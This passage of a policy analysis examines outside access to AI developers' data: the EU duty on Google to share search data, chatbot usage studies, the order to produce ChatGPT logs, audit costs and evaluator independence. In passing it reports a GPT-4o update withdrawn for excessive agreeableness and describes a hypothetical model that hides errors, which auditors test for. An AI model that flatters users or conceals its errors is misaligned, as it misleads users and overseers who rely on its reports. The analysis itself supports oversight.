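The Commission lets Google charge only the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return, although Google wanted to charge for the data's value. Recipients as large as a gatekeeper may have to pay an additional margin. ChatGPT's search function has about four times as many EU users as the usual gatekeeper threshold of 45 million, so OpenAI might pay more than a smaller search engine.

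Basing prices on cost is sensible, because a price based on value could make newcomers pay for the advantage the law is meant to reduce. But Google can then expect to earn almost nothing from this data, so it has little reason to want customers. Wolters Kluwer notes that the usual risk when a company must license its technology is overcharging. Here, Google has more reason to delay access or make the data less useful.

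Even cost-based prices can be hard on small companies, because the recipients share the recurring common costs equally, whatever their size. If those costs came to €6 million a year, six recipients would each pay €1 million. If three dropped out, the others would each pay €2 million.

Research access has a similar problem. A developer would earn little or nothing from a university's queries, so it would have no commercial reason to answer them quickly. An AI law would need deadlines, daily penalties and a rule on who pays for computing power.

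### Who checks the company that shares?

DuckDuckGo's Mähl complains that recipients face strict outside audits but Google does not, even though Google reports the costs that determine the price and runs the filters that determine what rivals receive. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this dispute, but the complaint is reasonable because Google's first data set left out 90 to 100% of unique searches.

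The Commission reviews Google's cost estimates and its methods for detecting personal data, and it can reopen the case if the facts change. But its staff will find it hard to notice if a filter removes too much. An outside engineer could run a known set of searches through the filter and check which ones it removes.

Google also assesses whether its rivals qualify. Wolters Kluwer considers it inappropriate for Google to judge whether another country controls a rival, because Google lacks the intelligence information that governments have to make that decision.

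AI rules could easily copy these mistakes. The protections that developers want mostly constrain researchers. A technical supervisor should also test the developer's interface to confirm that it gives access to the right model and leaves nothing out. The supervisor could do this without deciding which questions researchers may ask.

### How long rivals waited

| Remedy | Start | Access for rivals |
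|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | US lawsuit, January 1949 | January 1956 |
| Microsoft's interfaces in the EU | Sun's complaint, December 1998 | October 2007, at a price the Commission accepted |
| Google's search data in the US | US lawsuit, October 2020 | Appeals still open in December 2026 |
| Google's search data in the EU | Duty applied, March 2024 | Due in January 2027 |

The EU's fixed duty has been the quickest of the four, but it will still have taken almost three years to produce data that rivals might want. The Commission spent two of those years in talks with Google. A frontier model can be out of date within months, so a remedy that takes three years would often apply to a model no longer in use.

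Wolters Kluwer criticises the Commission for not providing interim access while Google and its rivals settle the price. Interim access can keep a price dispute from blocking the use of patents that companies need in order to meet a technical standard. An AI law could likewise grant researchers the undisputed part of their request at once, such as ordinary queries to the model, while a regulator considers their request for access to the model's internal activity.

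### Access for rivals and access for researchers

Competition remedies are meant to help other companies build better products, while research access usually excludes those companies. Google must provide both kinds of access in the EU, under almost opposite conditions.

| | Digital Markets Act, Article 6(11) | Digital Services Act, Article 40, internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help rivals improve their search engines | Help people understand and reduce systemic risks |
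| Who can apply | Companies with a real search business in the EU, or well-funded newcomers | Researchers independent of commercial interests |
| Use of the data | Recipients improve their own product and may not pass the data on | Researchers answer an approved question and publish the results free of charge |

DuckDuckGo can apply for records of what people search for and click on, but it cannot become a vetted researcher. AlgorithmWatch can ask a regulator for data on how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. It cannot buy the search records because it does not run a search engine, and DuckDuckGo could not pass them on.

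The two rights are best kept separate. If a start-up could use research access to study an incumbent's training methods, the incumbent's trade-secret objection would be much stronger. Researchers bound by the rules for search engines could not share the records behind their findings, so other experts would struggle to check those findings.

A research mandate for AI would therefore not give the hospital software start-up the model or data it needs to compete, though the start-up could read what researchers published about the incumbent's failures. To get more, it would need a duty like Article 6(11), and the Commission's ban on training general-purpose models suggests that even such a duty might not help it build a rival to a frontier model.

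## Should outsiders also see how AI systems are used?

AI developers hold records of chatbot use that are more revealing than the search records Google must share with rivals. Outsiders could use these records to find harms that tests of a model would miss, but at present they mostly have to rely on summaries that the labs prepare themselves. There is a good case for letting researchers run their own queries on the full records, and a much weaker one for giving conversations to competitors.

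### What tests of a model cannot show

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories. Each history contained every message and reply, the time, and the model that answered. Some also included files people had uploaded and the answers they had rated. OpenAI can compare such histories across hundreds of millions of accounts.

A test shows how a model answers questions the tester thought of, but some harms depend on who is asking, how often, and what they do afterwards. A kind reply to a lonely person looks good in a test, even if that person then stops seeing friends. To study this kind of dependence on a chatbot, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to classify over three million ChatGPT conversations and ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. According to the summary in *How People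 Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), emotional use was concentrated in a small group but had measurable effects on well-being.

Fraud and spam can also look harmless in a single conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic noticed many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but the accounts belonged to an automated spam network, which Anthropic banned.

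Effects on jobs are harder to see, even with usage data. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and junior posts had become a smaller share of its technical hiring. Wilmers and colleagues could compare the two trends because they had both usage and hiring records. Conversations alone show what people asked for but not whether anyone lost a job, so researchers would need to combine them with employment data.

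### What the labs publish about themselves

Anthropic's main tool is Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. On 19,476 invented transcripts with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

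Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, in June. Earlier editions each drew on a single week of use, while this one sampled conversations every day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ChatGPT. Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, explains that the team had GPT-5 classify the messages.

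| | Clio study, 2024 | Economic Index, June 2026 | ChatGPT study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1 million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans | Daily samples from Claude's products, plus a survey of about 9,700 users linked to their usage | Messages from consumer accounts, May 2024 to July 2025 |
| Main results | Building web and mobile apps made up over 10% of use | Personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends; explanations were the most common result, at 17% | Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70%; advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations |
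| Who is missing | Business customers | The survey leaves out people who rarely use Claude, and only 12% of respondents were women | Business customers, under-18s and people who had not logged in |

Outsiders cannot repeat any of these studies on the original conversations. Chatterji and colleagues offer their code on request, but not the messages. Six of the seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. The sample size is also unclear from the summaries. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

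The companies also choose the categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's "practical guidance" category covers both medical symptoms and religious practice. A doctor therefore cannot use the published figures to learn how many people ask ChatGPT about symptoms.

Anthropic's staff can see more than the company publishes. When they use Clio to look for misuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. This access is reasonable for catching spammers, but the public learns about misuse only when the company decides to report it.

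### Anthropic's trial with outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions about how people use its AI. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only the categories the conversations were sorted into and the counts, not the conversations themselves.

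Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company could review the researchers' work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude. It had no other say over the findings, and it gave the public the same aggregate data as the researchers. Contrary to earlier research, the Stanford team found that in over half of conversations people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo.

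This is a real advance on the labs' own reports, because outsiders chose the questions. But Anthropic selected them, all from organizations it already knew. It also redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly to hide how people had got around Claude's safeguards.

A more serious problem is that nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. For example, it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. The 94% accuracy figure does not show that such answers are reliable, because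 it came from sorting conversations by topic, not from judging Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

Anthropic therefore advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is, which is often what a regulator most needs to know. Researchers could get better estimates by giving Claude fixed choices, including "nothing notable", and having people check a random sample of its answers. Checking 400 conversations would be enough to estimate Claude's error rate to within about five percentage points.

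### Research on donated and public chats

Researchers who cannot get data from a lab can ask users for it. ChatGPT lets people download their full history, and European data protection law gives them a right to their data. Other researchers use public collections of chats.

| Collection | What it contains | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1 million ChatGPT conversations, April 2023 to May 2024; a later version has 4.8 million | People chose to use a public chatbot on the site Hugging Face, often for casual or creative tasks |
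| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 1 million conversations with various models | Many users were testing what the models could do |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | Participants do paid online micro-work, and two thirds are men |

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes how WildChat's creators gathered its first million conversations with users' consent. The collection is useful because anyone can reread the chats and challenge a finding. But it is a poor guide to Claude, because some questions that Anthropic's partners first tested successfully on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

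Donated histories follow the same people for years, and donors can state their age and gender, so researchers don't have to guess from names. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found uses that OpenAI's categories had hidden, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. By the end of their study, people were expressing themselves, rather than asking for information or a task, in roughly a fifth or more of conversations in each of the four countries, compared with 11% of messages in OpenAI's study. This gap is a good reason to check OpenAI's figure in those countries, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong, because the two studies covered different people and periods.

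Users who donate their chats for research differ from those who do not. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of the chatbot service Character.AI who did not donate their chats with 237 who did. People who were single, had used chatbots for longer or confided more in them were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users and those with higher well-being were less likely. A study of dependence based on donated chats could therefore miss some of the intensive users who are most relevant to it.

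Donation studies are also too small to find rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a random sample of 1,252 people would have only a 12% chance of including at least one victim. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) had just 36 participants. The labs' records are large enough to find such cases, but only if someone looks for them and the privacy filters don't remove them.

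### Do usage data keep incumbents ahead?

Usage data could give incumbents a self-reinforcing advantage. A company with more users sees more of its product's failures, fixes them sooner and attracts still more users, while a start-up learns too slowly to catch up. The strength of this effect depends on how much each extra record helps a company that already has millions of them.

Search engines provide the best evidence. Suppose a large engine has ten times as many users as a small one, and both companies estimate what share of people click on a given result. For a common search, the large engine has 10,000 observations, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point. The small one has 1,000 observations and a margin of about three points, which is nearly as useful. For a rare search, they have 100 and 10 observations, so the margins are about 10 and 31 points, and the small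 engine's estimate is close to a guess.

Experiments fit this pattern. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022), Tobias Klein and three colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the remaining difference came from less popular searches. But old data may add little, since Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept their logs for a shorter time.

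Better search results do not always win customers. Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025) that sharing Google's click data with Microsoft would do little to change the two companies' market shares. Users' inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality mattered more.

The evidence for chatbots is thinner. One sign that usage data help comes from Anthropic staff quoted by the software developer Willison. To make Claude less likely to refuse harmless requests, they say, they look at the topics that Clio finds, then hire people to write training data on those topics and generate more by machine. They do not train on the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues say that competition discourages labs from releasing usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers.

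However, a conversation is often harder to learn from than a click, because people may like an answer that is wrong or flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. Coding is probably an exception, since a developer can see whether the program ran.

Usage data also seem unlikely to explain most of the incumbents' lead in general ability. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, although their developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. The data may matter more for specialised work. A developer whose model has summarised a million patient records has probably seen unusual abbreviations that a start-up would not think to test for.

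Nobody outside the labs seems to have run an experiment like Klein's on a leading chatbot. A lab could train two copies of a model, one with and one without guidance from usage data, and let outsiders compare them. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that usage data creates a self-reinforcing advantage is plausible but not a strong enough reason to make labs hand over conversations.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

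A copyright case has forced OpenAI to give outsiders far more conversations than any research programme has. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, even if users asked for their deletion or privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*).

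The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI later proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In a November filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did.

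MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and that a district judge upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. In March, Wang also ordered the company to hand over 88 million older logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

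OpenAI's argument about relevance is weaker than it looks, because the publishers can't work out how often ChatGPT copies articles without also seeing conversations in which it didn't. Researchers need ordinary conversations for the same reason. If they find ten cases of dangerous medical advice, they can't tell how common the problem is unless they know whether those cases came from a hundred conversations or a million.

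The privacy objection is stronger. A user might tell ChatGPT that she is the only dentist on a small island and plans to leave her husband. Software can delete her name, but her neighbours would still recognise her. The court relied on further protection, including "attorneys' eyes only" limits on who could read the logs, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

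These limits work for a lawsuit, where a few lawyers need the evidence and have no right to publish it, but they would not work for research that others have to check. A research mandate should also drop the requirement to keep deleted chats, because people who delete a conversation about their health clearly don't want it kept.

### Protecting people while using their chats

Publishing only totals protects privacy best, but totals can still reveal information about individuals. If a table covers 100 conversations and lists 70 with low frustration and 29 with medium, readers can work out that exactly one user was highly frustrated. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, notes that Clio drops groups below a minimum size, for example 50 chats. Anthropic judged it possible but impractical for attackers to plant conversations to expose a particular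 user, partly because they would not know in advance which weeks the company would sample.

Anthropic also hired specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from its research trial. In two weeks they could not identify any user, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned to make the minimum group size much larger. This makes the data safer but removes more of the rare cases. For example, a minimum of 1,000 users would hide a fraud that had reached 300 users.

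Researchers could study such cases by reading de-identified conversations in a secure room like those of the US Census Bureau, but they might recognise someone they know. One person reading a conversation a minute for eight hours each working day would also need over 160 years to read 20 million.

Combining the two methods would expose far fewer people's conversations. Software would classify the full sample inside the secure system, and researchers would read only the few hundred conversations needed to check the classifications. The computing should be cheap, since Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at about $49. Privacy and legal review take more effort, and Anthropic says they made its trial slow and expensive. A mandate would need to fund these reviews, or a queue would soon form.

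### Three kinds of mandate

| | Published statistics | Research access to samples | Sharing with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Regular figures under definitions set by a regulator | Answers to researchers' questions, with a way to check them | Conversations or ratings that rivals can use to improve their products |
| Main aim | Inform the public and make companies comparable | Find harms and test companies' claims | Help competitors catch up |
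| Risk to privacy | Low if the groups are large | Moderate, and manageable in a secure system | High, because many companies would hold copies |

Legislators have started with statistics. California's SB 243, a 2025 law by state senator Steve Padilla, will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in 2025 that large companies report how many jobs they cut or created because of AI. Employers are a sensible source for this data because a chatbot's developer cannot see who was dismissed.

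Researchers with access to usage data would find problems that nobody had thought to count. Pierri and colleagues' proposal to extend the Digital Services Act to large language models comes closest to providing this access. A rule for all large chatbots should let researchers write their own questions, as Anthropic's trial did, but have a regulator choose the researchers.

The best-known plan for sharing data with rivals, which predates chatbots, is Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge's proposal in *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018) that companies share more data with competitors as their market share grows. This could work for clicks on common searches, but chatbot conversations are longer, more personal and much harder to anonymize.

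Better statistics could give start-ups some of the same help without sharing anyone's conversations. Anthropic's staff used lists of topics to decide what training data to commission. If every large developer had to publish detailed figures on what people ask for and where its model fails, a start-up could learn that medical abbreviations cause many errors and commission its own examples. The hospital could use the same figures to choose a product.

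## Does outside access weaken the incumbents' advantage or protect it?

Incumbents know more about their models than regulators and the public do, and they have more customers, money and experience than their rivals. Outside access can directly narrow the gap in knowledge. Its effect on competition is indirect, and it could either weaken or protect the incumbents' advantage over rivals. Published figures on where chatbots fail could help a start-up, but complying with the law that mandates access could cost the start-up proportionally more than it costs an incumbent.

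No study appears to have measured that effect among AI developers, and so far there has been little to measure. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and by mid-September 2026 European regulators had not approved any request for internal platform data. The best available evidence is about restaurants, concrete suppliers and company accounts.

### Who could use what outsiders find

On 19 November, 26 members of the US House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the members want independent experts to brief them alongside developers and officials. Experts who have never seen a lab's records would have to base much of their advice on what the lab publishes. A professor with access to training records could have told legislators, before Anthropic did, that most new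 Claude models fell below the computing threshold in their laws.

However, the knowledge has to reach legislators and the public, and giving it to the executive branch does not guarantee that. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

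Buyers benefit if outsiders run the same test on several products. If a hospital reads that one system garbles one patient record in 5,000, it cannot tell whether that is good until it sees the error rate of a competing system. An unknown start-up with a lower error rate would then have evidence to counter the incumbent's reputation.

Small developers could also reuse the tests. Designing a good test for hidden errors takes specialists months, but if a university team publishes its code, a start-up can run the test for the price of computing. But developers can train their models on published questions, which makes the scores meaningless, so auditors may keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. One compromise is to publish the method and last year's questions while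 keeping the current ones private.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards based on their hygiene inspections, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display them. Inspectors had visited for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, scores had made no difference to revenue. Afterward, a restaurant with an A earned 5% more on average than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

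The fall in illness became a standard argument for disclosure laws. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues could reproduce the figure from the original five years of data, but it did not hold when they used a longer record. Hospital data going back to 1983 showed that a salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced, so illness was already falling by then. The original method also found almost the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

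In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline relative to central and northern California, but found the decline insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Their critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data left no evidence of an effect. The critics have the stronger case, because the rest of Southern California went through the same outbreak and is therefore the natural comparison.

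Losing the illness result also weakens the finding on inspection scores. Jin and Leslie had used it to rule out that inspectors became more generous once a grade was at stake. Without it, the scores aren't enough to be sure that kitchens got cleaner.

The revenue finding matters more for competition, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it. If it holds, customers who could see a trustworthy grade moved their spending to better-rated restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found a similar effect. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert cut them by a further 9%. The alert added little information to the score, so presentation seems to matter a good deal. A hospital's purchasing department is more likely to act on an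 error rate in a comparison table than on the same number deep inside a 200-page risk report.

Jin and Leslie lacked suitable data to measure how the cards affected prices. They thought grades might make customers more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant, which would increase competition. But grades also make restaurants look more different, and a restaurant with a rare A can charge more. AI buyers could face the same trade-off if only one or two developers did well on a published safety test.

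### Danish concrete

Denmark's competition authority learned in the 1990s that openness can also help sellers. Concrete companies had public list prices but gave customers secret discounts, typically 25 to 30%. The authority thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites and publish them roughly every quarter, with each company's name.

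Prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2%. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) looked most closely at the area around Aarhus, Denmark, where four plants supplied nearly the whole market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Companies' prices had differed from the average by up to 30%, but the range narrowed to about 2 to 4%, and the deepest discounts disappeared.

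A secret discount is worth offering because it can win a customer before competitors notice. Suppose a company sells concrete at 400 kroner a cubic metre and cuts the price to 360 for a big builder. If competitors learn of the cut only by rumour, the company may keep the extra business for a year. If the government publishes the cut three months later, competitors match it, and everyone sells at 360 to the same customers as before. Because each company can foresee this, none cuts its price.

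Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when output was over 50% higher, so they were unlikely to have run short of capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, had fallen. The case that publication was to blame is convincing but not conclusive, because they had no prices from before publication or from regions that the authority left out. The authority held some earlier figures and refused to share them.

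The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite research on American railways, which raised their rates for carrying grain after Congress made them disclose contract terms. Two of the three later wrote in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) that economists often disagree about whether such openness helps or harms.

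The frontier AI market also has few sellers, so a mandate should distinguish between facts about quality and facts about commercial terms. Researchers rarely need to publish what a particular hospital pays for a system or how much spare computing capacity a lab has. Error rates are safer to publish, because a company that sees a competitor's lower rate has a reason to improve its own. But if every lab had to report how long it tested each model, all of them might settle on the shortest period that regulators tolerated. A legal minimum testing period would limit that risk.

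Some people would welcome less competition between labs. An agreement to develop AI more slowly works only if each company can see when another breaks it, just as high concrete prices lasted because everyone could see any discount. Outside access could make OpenAI's proposed common limits on development easier to enforce. But the same access could also give a few incumbents a respectable way to stop competing, so a competition authority should see any such agreement.

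### Fixed costs

Some costs of opening a model to outsiders hardly depend on the developer's size. Every company needs a secure interface, lawyers to review requests and staff to answer questions. In the invented figures below, these cost $10 million a year, and each model under audit adds $2 million.

| | Start-up | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $600 million | $30 billion |
| Models under audit | 1 | 5 |
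| Fixed cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of auditing the models | $2 million | $10 million |
| Total | $12 million | $20 million |
| Share of revenue | 2% | 0.07% |
| Payment if both share the total in proportion to revenue | $0.6 million | $31.4 million |

The start-up's burden is 30 times heavier relative to its revenue. A revenue threshold like Illinois's $500 million spares smaller companies but creates a cliff, since a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would then owe $12 million. Sharing the costs in proportion to revenue would be fairer. This could cover the auditors' fees and a common interface, but probably not the time of each company's own staff.

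American accounting rules show a milder version of the same pattern. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to assess their own financial controls, and larger ones must also have an auditor attest to that assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's investigative office, cites a survey of companies' internal compliance costs. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million a year, less than twice the $1 million to $1.3 million spent by those with $1 billion to $10 billion. In GAO's own small sample, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from the auditor's attestation.

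Sarbanes-Oxley was harder on small companies in its early years. According to older GAO figures in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents.

These costs are unlikely to decide who can build a frontier model. Even the start-up's $12 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a state-of-the-art model. The fees would matter more to a company that is just above the threshold and adapts or sells models on thin margins.

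Delay might hurt a newcomer more than fees would. The EU code's figure for outside testing is 20 business days, or four weeks. An incumbent can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a newcomer preparing to release its first model has little else to sell. If the newcomer spends $10 million a week, the wait costs it $40 million, unless the tests run alongside work it would have done anyway. A regulator could reduce this cost by guaranteeing small developers a testing slot on a fixed date.

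### When an audit becomes a badge

Exempting small companies from audits saves them money, but it can also make them look less trustworthy. GAO reports that investors may have less confidence in companies without an auditor's attestation and therefore demand a higher return. Similarly, if hospitals began to accept only audited AI systems, a start-up that was legally exempt from audits would still need one to sell to them.

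Buyers may also overestimate what the badge shows. GAO cites a study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of them in time, but had given the other 66% a favourable opinion and revised it only after the problem became public. AI auditors have fewer agreed methods than accountants, so they could easily do worse.

Campaigners call a weak audit that gives false assurance "audit-washing". Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* covers a report from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, which warned that bad audits can distract from the harms they are supposed to reduce, or even excuse them. Bad audits would also distort competition, because if every developer that can afford an audit passes it, buyers learn only which developers had the money for one.

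Making the audit voluntary would not solve the problem. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online, and only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to post than weaker A-grade ones. They think the best restaurants were partly showing that they did not need to prove themselves. A famous AI lab might likewise skip a voluntary audit without losing customers, while an unknown competitor might have to pay for one. A mandate would at least require the famous lab to show its results too.

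Two changes would make the badge fairer. A small developer below the threshold could choose a subsidised audit, and the auditor could publish results instead of just a pass or fail. A hospital could then see that a start-up's model hid errors in one task out of 1,000 and an incumbent's in one out of 200, even if both had passed.

### Which evaluators can use the access

A legal right to test models is worth little to an evaluator who cannot afford to run them. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned of a "tokenocracy" at a panel discussion in September. He meant that only people with tokens (the units by which developers charge for using their models) and access to powerful chips can do the research that holds labs accountable. If he is right, a mandate might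 mostly benefit a few rich universities and large consultancies, some of which also sell services to the labs.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on this point. It examines who designed 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and who controlled their computing power, data, funding and access to models. It then judges how freely the African participants could choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work.

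In three projects, African teams designed the tests but relied on outside organisations for the means to run them. None achieved more than partial independence. One of them, IrokoBench, a set of language tests, depended on free credits and other short-term support from five sources, each with its own application. Only two projects achieved high independence, and in both the team controlled the design and the resources.

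Money alone does not explain the difference. One of the two independent projects, SAfriSenti, had no external funding and used its university's hardware and some rented computing. The other had a grant and used about 20 hours of high-end chip time for its main study. A study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that contributed the images had no part in designing the evaluation or analysing the results.

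Wealthier countries can end up in a similar position. Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud and phishing for one of them, but the published reports do not show it running any models, and the same is true of Canada. The documents do not establish whether the two countries were shut out or agreed to specialise.

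The findings support Frazier's worry only in part. They suggest that an evaluator with secure control over modest resources can be more independent than one with generous credits that a company can withdraw. But the two most independent projects studied speech recognition and sentiment detection in text, which need far less computing power than testing a frontier model. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link between independence and control over resources is partly true by definition. The 12 projects are also too few to support statistical conclusions.

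This is a reason for a mandate to give researchers a multi-year allowance that developers cannot cancel, as Adan and colleagues recommend, and to let small teams write and run their own tests. Otherwise, access could go mainly to evaluators the incumbents already know.

### One request under three laws

Suppose an outsider asks a leading developer for the results of its tests for whether its model hides errors, and for records of what it did about them. The files show that the model hid an error in one task out of 200, and in one out of 1,000 after the developer retrained it. They also show that the developer skipped the test before one release, although it had promised in its published safety framework to run the test every time.

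The table compares three possible laws: a right of access for vetted researchers modelled on Article 40, an Illinois-style audit requirement, and a duty to share with competitors modelled on the rule for Google's search data.

| Who learns | Vetted researchers | Auditor chosen by the developer | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Both error rates and the skipped test | The skipped test, in a redacted report | Nothing, unless a rival complains |
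| Hospital | Both error rates and the skipped test | The skipped test, but probably not the rates | Nothing directly |
| Start-up | The same as the hospital, plus a test it can reuse | The same as the hospital | The failed tasks and perhaps the retraining method, if it qualifies and can pay |
| Other incumbents | The same as the start-up | The same as the hospital | The same as the start-up, with more staff and computing power to exploit it |

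Vetted researchers give the hospital and the regulator the most useful information, if they publish the rates and the method. The start-up can test its own model in the same way but does not learn how the incumbent fixed the problem, so the incumbent keeps its trade secret. This law's weakness is that somebody has to think of the question and wait for approval. An auditor would check the promise every year, even if no academic was interested.

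Of the options, sharing with rivals helps the start-up most, but the other incumbents might gain even more from it. A company with thousands of engineers can use a competitor's failed tasks to improve its model faster than a company with 20. The developer would also have less reason to look for hidden errors if it had to give every solution to its competitors. And because the recipients could not pass the data on, the hospital would benefit only if competition eventually gave it a better or cheaper product.

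The audit and the research right complement each other. The auditor could confirm that the developer's list of tests was complete, and researchers could then request the results that mattered to buyers. Neither would need the retraining method except to check whether the fix had worked.

### Who thinks access would entrench the incumbents?

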